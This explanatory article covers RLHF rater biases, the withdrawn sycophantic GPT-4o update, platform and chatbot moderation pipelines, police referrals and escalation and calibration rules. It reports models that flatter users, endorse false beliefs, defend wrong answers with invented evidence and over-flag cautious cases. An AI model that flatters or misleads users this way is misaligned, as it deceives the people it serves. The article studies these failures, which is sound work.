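A taste that raters share can do more harm, because it can make most of them choose the wrong answer. Suppose that A is correct and B is wrong, and that 60 percent of raters would choose A if both were equally well presented. A's score is then 0.41 higher than B's. If B is made longer and more flattering, and raters' liking for those qualities adds 0.80 to its score, B's score becomes 0.39 higher than A's. Only 40 percent of raters now choose A, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. Hiring more raters would make the estimate of that 40 percent more precise but would not correct the error.

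Even inconsistency may not be entirely random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of their raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half did. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. The scale could explain part of the difference in scores, since a rater who scores everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers have not shown that removing these raters produces a better reward model.

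### Do raters reward flattery?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for its source in comparisons Anthropic had collected from raters. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), they found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

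Later measurements suggest a smaller and more uneven effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how strongly answers in three datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, where the researchers worked.

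Much of that agreement was appropriate because the user was right, but the averages hide some cases where it wasn't. When users made moral or personal claims that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavoured it. The results evidently depend a great deal on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

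A small bias can still grow during training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens in an idealised version of RLHF. If answers that endorse a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it, even light training makes endorsement more common. Only comparisons between an endorsement and a correction matter, and a few corrections that raters strongly prefer can outweigh many slight preferences for endorsement.

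They then tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a wrong suggestion from the user. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, and corrections scored higher for the rest. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger pool made sycophancy more common on the questions where endorsements scored higher and rarer on the others.

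Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because the raters themselves hold the misconception the chatbot should correct. They have not tested this, but it would fit the Chatbot Arena result.

Training can also make a chatbot more persuasive without making it much more accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained with RLHF learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. People approved a larger share of the models' answers, though barely more of the answers were correct.

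### Why OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

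OpenAI mainly blamed feedback from ordinary users, not its hired raters. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said it focused too much on short-term feedback. It called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the buttons from changes to the chatbot's memory and training data.

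The checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar feedback. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the numbers looked good.

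### Length and polish

Raters have a modest preference for long answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers were only slightly longer on average, and that length alone poorly predicted which answer raters chose. Individual raters also differ in how much detail they want, as the necklace example suggests.

Training can turn this slight preference into a strong one. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a small difference in length. Correcting for this bias can do harm, because people sometimes want the longer answer. In one set of experiments the paper describes, two corrections for length made the reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on questions where raters did prefer more detail. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school maths problems and found that some of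 the best now overcorrect and penalise length.

Reward models can add biases that their raters do not have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of people and reward models on answers altered to be longer, vaguer, more structured, more flattering or heavier in jargon. The models differed most from people on vagueness and jargon and least on structure, so chatbots' habit of organising answers with headings and lists may be closer to what raters like.

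Clear instructions might help raters focus on substance. The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) were told to do so, and only 5.9 percent of their written explanations mentioned style and 1.4 percent mentioned qualities the researchers classed as sycophantic. But a rater swayed by a friendly tone may not realise it, so the explanations may understate its influence.

### Judging without the expertise or the time

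Raters are more likely to judge an answer by its style when they cannot judge its content. Google's contractor GlobalLogic used to tell Gemini raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The December 2024 instruction instead read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", TechCrunch reported. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters could skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had been a way to pass the task to someone better qualified.

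Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson told Engadget that the change would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were to judge only the parts they understood. Android Authority found that explanation plausible but doubted it would satisfy sceptics (*Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output*, 2024).

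The defence works if Google keeps ratings of style separate from ratings of accuracy. If it combines them, a polished answer could earn credit for its style without losing any for a technical error. Workers' accounts also suggest that the limit was not always respected. In the Guardian investigation that Casilli reposted, one rater said he was told to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he had "no knowledge" of either. Another worker, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who was not an expert, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer.

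Time pressure probably has a similar effect, because tone and layout are quicker to judge than facts. Reading two 500-word answers takes around four minutes, so a Gemini rater with a 15-minute limit has eleven minutes left to check every claim and write up the rating. Rachael Sawyer had ten minutes per task. Jackson-Artis said her managers first told her to put quality before quantity, then to "just get the numbers done". These accounts show why raters might make more mistakes, but they don't measure the increase.

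A hurried rater might also ask a chatbot for help. Nvidia banned this for its comparisons, but some raters may have done it anyway. Most of the Gemini raters who spoke to The Guardian said they avoided such tools, having seen how companies build them. If many raters consulted the same chatbot, they would tend to make the same mistakes. They would then agree more often, and since agreement is the usual check on quality, the data would look better even though the ratings were less independent.

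### Which remedies work?

Taking a majority vote among several raters works well against random mistakes. If each rater is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time and a majority of five about 94 percent. But voting amplifies a shared preference for the wrong answer. If 60 percent of raters prefer the wrong answer, a majority of five will choose it 68 percent of the time.

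*JudgmentBench* shows the effect of averaging. The researchers had an AI model write legal work at three intended levels of quality, then asked practising lawyers to compare the results. Individual choices matched the intended order only 66.9 percent of the time, but the rankings produced by combining them had an average correlation of 0.908 with that order, where 1 would be a perfect match. When lawyers scored the work against rubrics instead, the correlation was only 0.150, and the scoring took more than twice as long. The comparison depends on the researchers' choice of rubrics and on their assumption that the AI's "better" versions really were better.

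Companies often discard outlying judgments and average the rest. Nvidia's researchers did this for *HelpSteer2* (2024), as they did for the later comparisons, and also removed raters who often disagreed with others. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706, though deleting disagreements was bound to raise it. If most disputes are about taste, this filtering removes minority preferences along with mistakes.

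Expert raters can catch errors that others miss, but their preference for an answer does not show that it is safe. For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The model that clinicians preferred most received failing scores for harmlessness 18 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for a model near the bottom of the ranking. The models did not all answer the same cases, so this does not prove that the first was more dangerous.

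Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' individual choices than the same clinicians' scores for accuracy and harmlessness did. Clarity and completeness matter in medical advice, so not all of this is bias. But a developer who wants safe answers should ask raters about safety separately. Elhassan and colleagues also recalculated the ranking after reversing any choice where the clinician had given the rejected answer a better score for accuracy or harmlessness.

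**Modelling disagreement.** A reward model can also learn how divided raters are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models gave one answer a clear lead even when raters were split. They trained alternatives that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They then measured how often each model ranked a pair of answers that divided raters as more disputed than a pair that did not, where guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, an ordinary reward model scored 0.46. The best alternative scored 0.62 and predicted raters' choices no less accurately. The improvement is modest, and the method cannot correct a bias that nearly all raters share.

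The answers being compared must also differ enough for raters to disagree about them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent. Training on these sets made it easier to steer chatbots towards each value the researchers tested.

**AI critiques.** A developer can show raters an AI model's list of possible errors before they choose between answers. This should help most with mistakes that are hard to spot but easy to confirm, such as a bug in a long program. It could also pass the AI's biases on to the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that AI judges were more easily swayed than people by vague and sycophantic answers, and a rater who is short of time may not question a confident critique. To test whether critiques help, a developer could plant errors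 in some answers and compare how many errors raters catch, and how many correct answers they wrongly reject, with and without critiques.

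## How do machines and people divide the work of moderation?

On a large platform, software checks every post, and human moderators see only a small share. A post goes through a series of checks and reaches a moderator only if the earlier ones pass it on instead of settling the case. Chatbot companies check conversations in much the same way, but a private conversation has no audience to report it.

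### One post through a large platform

Suppose a user uploads a video of a shopkeeper with the caption "Everyone should pay this man a visit". The caption could be a recommendation or a call to intimidate him. Ofcom describes the stages such a post usually goes through, though their order varies between services.

Before a video appears, software turns it into a short fingerprint, or hash, and looks for a similar one in a database of hashes from files known to break the rules. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others change very little when someone resizes or compresses an image. For example, a platform might use 256-bit hashes and treat two images as the same if no more than 30 bits differ. A smaller copy of a known image might differ in 10 bits. An unrelated image would differ in about 128, because each bit has an even chance of matching.

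If the software finds a match, it blocks the upload. File matching is fast and spares moderators from seeing the same abuse image repeatedly. But it cannot recognise new material, and it does not factor in why someone posted a file, so a news report containing a propaganda clip may match just as the propaganda does. The shopkeeper's video is new, so it passes and goes live within seconds.

Platforms also use matching to extend moderators' decisions. Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023) interviewed platforms and software vendors for Ofcom. In *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, they explain that once a moderator has judged an item, a platform may find duplicates and apply the same decision to them. A single decision, right or wrong, can therefore settle thousands of cases.

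Platforms forward child sexual abuse material to organisations authorised to hold it, then immediately delete their own copies. Some vendors that build classifiers for this material never see it. According to Winder and colleagues, they ask an authorised body, such as a police force, to run the training.

Classifiers screen posts for violations that are not in the database, either before or after publication. A platform typically runs a post through many systems that tag it, then applies a set of rules to determine whether to block the post or send it for review. Suppose a threat classifier gives the shopkeeper's video a score of 0.7. The platform automatically removes only posts that score above 0.95, a threshold it chose by weighing wrongful removals against missed violations, so the video stays up for now.

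Classifiers handle enormous volumes of posts and are good at recognizing familiar patterns. However, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research and industry practice, reports that older classifiers catch explicit insults but miss sarcasm and coded references. These classifiers also tend to flag harmless statements that mention minority groups. A classifier that reads only a user's post about a shopkeeper cannot take into account that the same user accused the shopkeeper of theft the day before.

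Automatic removal is most common for spam. When a post's score is high but not high enough for removal, the platform can show the post to fewer people, cover it with a warning or limit sharing until a moderator reviews it. According to Ofcom, leaving suspicious posts up means fewer wrongful removals, but more people see the posts that turn out to be harmful.

The video now joins a queue, which software ranks by likely harm. A simple formula could multiply the probability that a post breaks the rules by its severity and the number of people likely to see it. With a probability of 0.7, a severity of 8 and probably another 500 views to come, the video's priority is 0.7 × 8 × 500 = 2,800. An insulting meme with a probability of 0.9, a severity of 1 and 3,000 expected views gets 2,700. The video goes first, but it would go second if the platform ranked posts by probability or reach alone. Giving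 more weight to severity and less to reach protects fewer people, but from worse content.

A threat against one person can wait a long time for review if few people are likely to see it. A harmful post that the classifiers score low and nobody reports never enters the queue. Hiring more moderators shortens the wait but does not bring these missed posts into the queue. Ofcom also notes that services may see diminishing returns as extra moderators work through less harmful posts.

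A moderator can consider the video and its caption together and may recognise a local joke or a threatening tone. Large platforms told Winder and colleagues that they needed people to make these judgements, because the same words can mean different things in different groups. But the moderator may have only seconds to decide, and the quarrel that explains the caption may be in another conversation.

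If a case is unclear, the moderator can pass it to a specialist who has more time, knows the language or law, and may have access to the account's history. Specialists see few cases, and they depend on the moderator to notice that a case is difficult, so they won't receive one if the moderator confidently misreads a caption.

If the platform removes the video, the user can usually appeal and supply facts that were missing at every earlier stage, for example that the shopkeeper is the user's father and the video is an advertisement. Some services also accept appeals from people who think a post should have been removed. Appeals don't uncover mistakes that nobody contests, and the post may no longer matter to anyone by the time an appeal succeeds.

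Not every service follows this sequence. A few have people check everything before publication, which is expensive. Private messaging services may rely on automatic filters or on action against accounts. Smaller platforms often buy their classifiers from vendors.

### Two kinds of automated judge

A trained classifier learns a rule from past decisions. An LLM can instead read the rule itself, a method that *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes under that name. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets it out as follows:

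prompt = instruction + policy + content

The model estimates the probability that the content breaks the policy, and the platform acts if

P(violation | prompt) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. For the shopkeeper's video, the policy might read "Remove posts that encourage people to intimidate an identifiable person". The content could include the video, the caption, and the account's name, country and recent posts. If those posts include yesterday's accusation of theft, the LLM has a clue that was missing from the video. It can also explain its decision, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does, although the explanation may not reflect how the model actually reached it.

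**Cost.** Kath and colleagues cite research in which a leading LLM cost orders of magnitude more per decision than a small trained model. LLM prices also vary a great deal. *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025), a study of moderation for messages attached to transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, measured the cost of checking a message of 1,000 bytes, which is roughly a long paragraph. Newer models have since replaced all of these:

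| Model | Seconds per message | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9 | $35 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.5 | $207 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | $690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.3 | $1,320 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | $4,450 |

At these prices, a platform with 100 million such posts a day would pay about $3,500 to $445,000 a day. Moderation brings in no direct revenue, as *CoPE* (2025) points out, so companies are always under pressure to spend less on it.

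**Speed.** Automated checks have to run on every post. According to *CoPE*, they must therefore either be very fast, which limits their accuracy, or run after publication, when people may already have seen the post. Older classifiers process all the words of a post at once, whereas an LLM produces its answer one token at a time.

Developers can narrow the gap between classifiers and LLMs by training a smaller LLM specifically for moderation. *BELLS-O* (2026) compared systems that check requests to chatbots and their answers. The leading specialised models took less than 250 milliseconds per request, while a large general model, gpt-oss-120b, took 724 milliseconds and detected a similar share of harmful requests. The researchers suspect that better-optimised servers could reduce this difference in speed. Some specialised models, including CoPE and Meta's Llama Guard, can also apply a policy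 supplied in the prompt, which gives platforms some of a classifier's speed and some of an LLM's flexibility.

A platform that moderates with an LLM can change a rule by editing the prompt, without labelling new examples, which is useful when new slang or a new kind of scam appears. But Neumann, Turk and colleagues point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) that someone still has to write the new prompt carefully and test it before use, which may take much longer than the edit.

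A platform can also use LLMs to label the examples that train a classifier. In one project that Kath and colleagues describe, three LLMs voted on labels for 48,330 examples of media bias. Classifiers trained on those labels performed 5 to 9 percent better than the same LLMs working from instructions alone. The result may not carry over to abuse, but the approach would quickly give a platform labels and a model that is cheap to run.

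An LLM's decision can depend on the wording of the prompt. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which the same model rated an implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one prompt and neutral under another. They also write that chatbots trained with RLHF tended to flag too much, probably because that training had made them cautious, while some models trained only to follow instructions flagged too little.

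*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that adding examples to the prompt had little or no benefit over the best written instructions, although earlier research in the survey found that three to five examples helped considerably. When the researchers chose examples to suit each item, Gemma 4's processing time rose from 0.95 to 14.74 seconds. Running Gemini 3.5 on the whole test cost about $113 with a fixed set of typical examples and $494 with examples that changed for each item. Perhaps newer models interpret written rules well enough that examples help less.

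Neumann and colleagues object on more basic grounds that a model usually follows its prompt, but even careful drafting cannot guarantee that it will. The platform's policy also ranks below the instructions of the company that developed the model, so the model may not follow the policy if the two conflict. They add that an LLM cannot take responsibility for a decision and should therefore only assist people.

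The argument about responsibility applies equally to trained classifiers, which platforms have used for years to remove posts automatically. In both cases the company can answer for the decision if it offers a real appeal. The objection has more force for communities that govern themselves. Volunteers who discuss a difficult post learn how their rules work and sometimes change them. If an LLM takes over those cases, the volunteers lose that practice, and they may begin to word their rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues describe this as a risk but have not measured how often it happens.

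Platforms often use a classifier for the easy cases and an LLM for the uncertain ones. If the LLM processed only 5 percent of 100 million daily posts, the GPT-4.1 bill above would fall from $69,000 to $3,450 a day. However, the LLM cannot correct the classifier's confident mistakes, because it never receives those posts. LLMs can also help moderators by summarising a long thread, pointing to the relevant rule or drafting an explanation for the user.

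### A conversation with a chatbot

A chatbot company can check both the user's request and the chatbot's answer. Checking the answer matters because an innocent question can still produce a harmful reply. Classifiers built for social media are poorly suited to checking requests. Kath and colleagues report that these classifiers miss many attempts to manipulate a chatbot, which seldom contain the insults the classifiers were trained to detect.

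OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, file matching and blocklists among the company's moderation tools. When one of these tools finds a problem, OpenAI usually issues a warning or blocks the answer, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. It may also stop the user from sharing the conversation, and may ban accounts for "egregious behavior".

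OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff review some flagged exchanges, reading the surrounding conversation and looking for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. A ban may cover the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. In a small number of serious cases, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

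Human reviewers are there to supply context. A novelist, a frightened student and someone planning an attack may all ask about the same weapon, and one message may not show which of them is writing. But even a reviewer who reads the whole conversation knows only what the user typed, not whether the user owns a gun or has told a friend it was all a joke.

Users can report problems too, but this seems to be a weak part of the system. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in which the campaign group's researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content in ChatGPT through OpenAI's form for EU users. OpenAI may have read some of the unanswered reports, but a user could not tell.

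OpenAI handles child sexual abuse material separately, reporting it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that reviews the reports and sends them to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, although several can concern the same user or file. Threats of violence lead to far fewer referrals, with just over 200 in the third quarter of that year. This is presumably partly because an abuse image is itself illegal, whereas a violent conversation may be fiction, anger or a plan.

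### When staff read a conversation and did not call the police

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and OpenAI's software flagged the account. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Some recommended it because they saw an imminent risk of serious harm (The Next Web, 2026). The company's leadership decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for doing so, and OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone.

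Canadian police alleged that the following February, the user killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, then took her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that she was 18. The police confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

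Both the software and the staff had detected the danger signs in this account. If anything failed, it was the rule for deciding when to tell someone outside the company. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, defended the original decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, saying that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning". But O'Leary (2026) wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user need not mention a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented an attack eight months later.

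OpenAI's system for spotting banned users did miss a second account that the user had opened. The company found the account only after the suspect's name became public.

Tumbler Ridge may not have been the only such case. In May 2026, AI Law Wiki (2026) reported that OpenAI employees had complained internally that the company was failing to alert the police when users described plans for violence. The account relies on unnamed sources and does not give the number of cases.

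OpenAI now refers more than 200 cases a quarter to law enforcement, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it has published no earlier figure for comparison. It also has not disclosed how many referrals led to charges or were mistaken. One referral concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

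His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators had less context than OpenAI's own staff. A question about violence can look quite different if the chatbot had just suggested the subject.

Anthropic faced a similar case in October 2026. Deputies arrested a Florida woman at home after she allegedly threatened, in a conversation with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). She faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026), which relied on the arrest report, described the same sequence as at OpenAI: an automated flag, a human review and then the police. Anthropic had not confirmed the case.

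### The privacy objection

People write things to a chatbot that they would never post, and many treat it as a diary or a therapist. A person who reads a flagged conversation may therefore see more private material than a moderator of public posts does, such as a confession, an illness or a thought the user would never have acted on. If users expect strangers to read such things, some may stop asking for help, including people a chatbot might have calmed or directed to a crisis line.

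OpenAI replies that it limits who can read conversations and what they can see, keeps the work on secure systems and requires reviewers to maintain confidentiality. It promises "privacy safeguards" and "clear review processes" in its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20. The company also cited privacy to explain why it is cautious about calling the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI must look for threats to life while protecting the vast majority of people, who use ChatGPT responsibly.

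These safeguards reduce the harm from each reading, but users still cannot tell how likely it is that someone will read their conversations. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised OpenAI for giving so little detail about its system for preventing violence. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, with anonymised examples and supporting data, but has not committed to publishing particular figures. The number of conversations that staff read, and the share they dismissed as harmless, would be a much better measure of the loss of privacy than the number of referrals.

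People also read conversations for reasons other than safety. Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (September 2026) described a programme in which OpenAI pays outside workers to read users' chats. They do this to evaluate its models, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), so being selected does not imply that a user did anything wrong. OpenAI anonymises the chats but acknowledges that some sensitive details may remain. Someone who mentions an unusual job, a small town and a recent divorce may be easy to identify without a name.

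Constantin adds that the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting personal data must tell people about its use. A company could meet much of this objection to evaluation by asking for permission first. Asking would not work for safety reviews, because a person planning an attack would refuse. The company also cannot keep those reviews anonymous if it may have to give the police a name.

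A company can also alert someone other than the police. OpenAI may notify parents when its software and reviewers detect signs that a teenager is in acute distress, but it shares only what they need to keep the teenager safe. In April 2026 it planned a similar option for adults, who would name a trusted contact in advance. Both options reveal less than a police referral, although a parent or friend may be the wrong person to alert if that parent or friend is the one in danger.

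### Which decisions people keep

People at Meta write the rules, check the software, and still make what the company calls the most complex, high-impact decisions. Its examples are making the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account and informing the police when the law requires it. Meta promises that users can still appeal the removal of a single post, but not that a person will decide the appeal.

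WordPress.com uses file matching and spam classifiers to find violations, but Automattic, the company that runs it, promises in *Digital Services Act* that a person will review every report a user sends. A service with billions of posts would likely need far more moderators to do the same.

At OpenAI, software can warn a user or block an answer without human involvement. The company says people assess the accounts and conversations flagged for possible violence and investigate the most serious cases before any referral to the police. OpenAI also reviews appeals against its enforcement decisions, but does not say whether a person does so.

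## When should a machine's decision go to a person?

A platform that automates most of its decisions still has to choose which ones a person should check. In principle, it should pay for a review whenever the harm prevented would outweigh the cost. To apply that rule, it needs to know how likely the machine is to be wrong about each case, but machines' own estimates of this are often inaccurate.

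### The escalation rule

Suppose the machine is right about a post with probability p, an error costs c_mis, a review costs c_rev, and reviewers get a share h of such cases wrong. If the machine decides alone, the platform can expect to lose

(1 − p) · c_mis

If a reviewer decides, the platform pays for the review and for the reviewer's own errors:

c_rev + h · c_mis

The review is worthwhile when the first amount is larger than the second. Dividing both by c_mis gives the rule:

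escalate if 1 − p > c_rev / c_mis + h

With a $0.50 review, a $10 error and reviewers who are wrong 5 percent of the time, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, so the platform should escalate when p is below 90 percent. A review costs $1.00 on average, including the reviewers' errors. Leaving the case to the machine costs an average of $1.50 when p is 85 percent and $0.50 when p is 95 percent.

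The threshold is higher in child safety. If an error costs $1,000, a specialist's review costs $5 and specialists are wrong 2 percent of the time, the platform should escalate any decision in which the machine's confidence is below 97.5 percent. Raising the cost of an error barely changes this threshold, because the specialist's errors become more expensive too. Even a free review would cause more errors than it prevented if the machine's confidence were above 98 percent and accurate.

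For spam, an error might cost $1 and a review $0.50. The machine would then send a decision to a person only if its confidence were below 45 percent. When it picks the likelier of two answers, its confidence is always at least 50 percent, so it never sends a spam decision to a person.

The rule treats all errors alike, which is a simplification. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) assigns separate losses to missing a violation and removing an acceptable post. In the main example, the loss is 5 for a miss, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review. If q is the probability that a post breaks the rules, the expected loss is 5q for leaving it up and 1 − q for removing it. Without reviewers, the machine should remove any post above about 17 percent. With reviewers, posts between 10 and 50 percent should go to them. A post with a 60 percent chance of breaking the rules comes down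 without review, because the expected loss from removing it is 0.4, less than the 0.5 for a review. Yadav describes these losses as a contested choice of values, and no formula can supply them.

### When reviewers can take only so many cases

Moderators have a limited number of hours, so a platform often can't buy every review that would pay for itself. It should then rank cases by how much a review would save,

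(1 − p − h) · c_mis − c_rev

and work down the list. In the first example, a case with a 30 percent chance of error saves $2.00. A case with only a 10 percent chance of error saves $4.50 if the error would cost $100, so it goes first even though the machine is more confident about it.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues similarly and adds that a reviewer must be able to fix the problem. In its test, when reviewers could check 20 percent of an LLM's answers, ranking answers by risk alone did almost as well as the paper's fuller ranking on the main measure of exposure to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, but that result depended on assumptions about which errors reviewers can act on.

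A review also delays the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its model, the best policy adds the harm from this delay to the price of the review. If one more case in the queue causes $0.80 of harm by holding up others, the threshold in the first example falls from 90 percent to 82 percent, then rises again as the queue clears.

Platforms have typically used fixed thresholds to decide which posts go to human reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024) explain in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that these can overload reviewers at busy times and underuse them at quiet ones. In 2023, Facebook reported about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer, so a tiny change in the share of uncertain posts could fill the review queue.

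Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, simulated what a limited number of moderators could do on Twitter, using 540,000 labelled tweets from one day in September 2022. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent of tweets that classifiers scored highest for hate. But only 0.29 percent of all tweets were hateful, so only about one in 22 tweets in that high-scoring group was hateful. The simulated moderators first reviewed tweets that seemed most hateful and were already attracting attention. With Twitter's reported staffing, they prevented 24.5 percent of people's exposure to hate, averaged over six languages.

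*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that moderators with limited time achieved more by reviewing the comments with the least certain classifier scores than by reviewing those with the highest toxicity scores.

The two approaches suit different systems. In the Twitter simulation, only people removed tweets. The machine left tweets up by default, so its chance of error on any tweet was the chance that the tweet was hateful. If software removes the highest-scoring posts by itself, most of the remaining doubt is about posts with middling scores.

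### Can the platform trust the machine's confidence?

The rule fails if p is wrong. Suppose a machine reports 95 percent confidence but is right only 85 percent of the time. The platform leaves these cases to the machine, expecting to lose $0.50 on each. It actually loses $1.50 on average, more than the $1.00 a review would have cost.

A machine is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the decisions it makes with 90 percent confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. To check this, engineers run it on posts whose correct labels they know, sort its decisions into groups by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the two against each other, and a perfectly calibrated machine follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

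ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in group b and N is the total. If 600 decisions average 95 percent confidence and 85 percent accuracy, and 400 average 70 percent confidence and 65 percent accuracy, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Because the ECE is an average, it can be low even when the gap between confidence and accuracy is large near the escalation threshold, where a gap is most harmful.

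*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six fairly small, open, general-purpose LLMs on about 1,400 items from seven safety tests. All six were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.126 to 0.368. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, reduced the error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It divides the logarithm of the model's odds by a number T, which engineers choose using labelled examples. The models needed values of T from 2.7, which lowers a stated 99 percent to 85 percent, to 9, which lowers it to 62 percent.

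Temperature scaling makes a fixed threshold meaningful, but it doesn't change how cases rank by confidence. A platform that always reviews the half of its model's decisions with the lowest confidence would therefore review the same posts with or without scaling. Hu found that this kind of review helped some models much more than others. Gemma 2 9B had an error rate of 17.3 percent on all items and 8.4 percent on the half it was most confident about. OLMo 2 7B had one of the lowest calibration errors but was still wrong on 24.7 percent of its most confident half.

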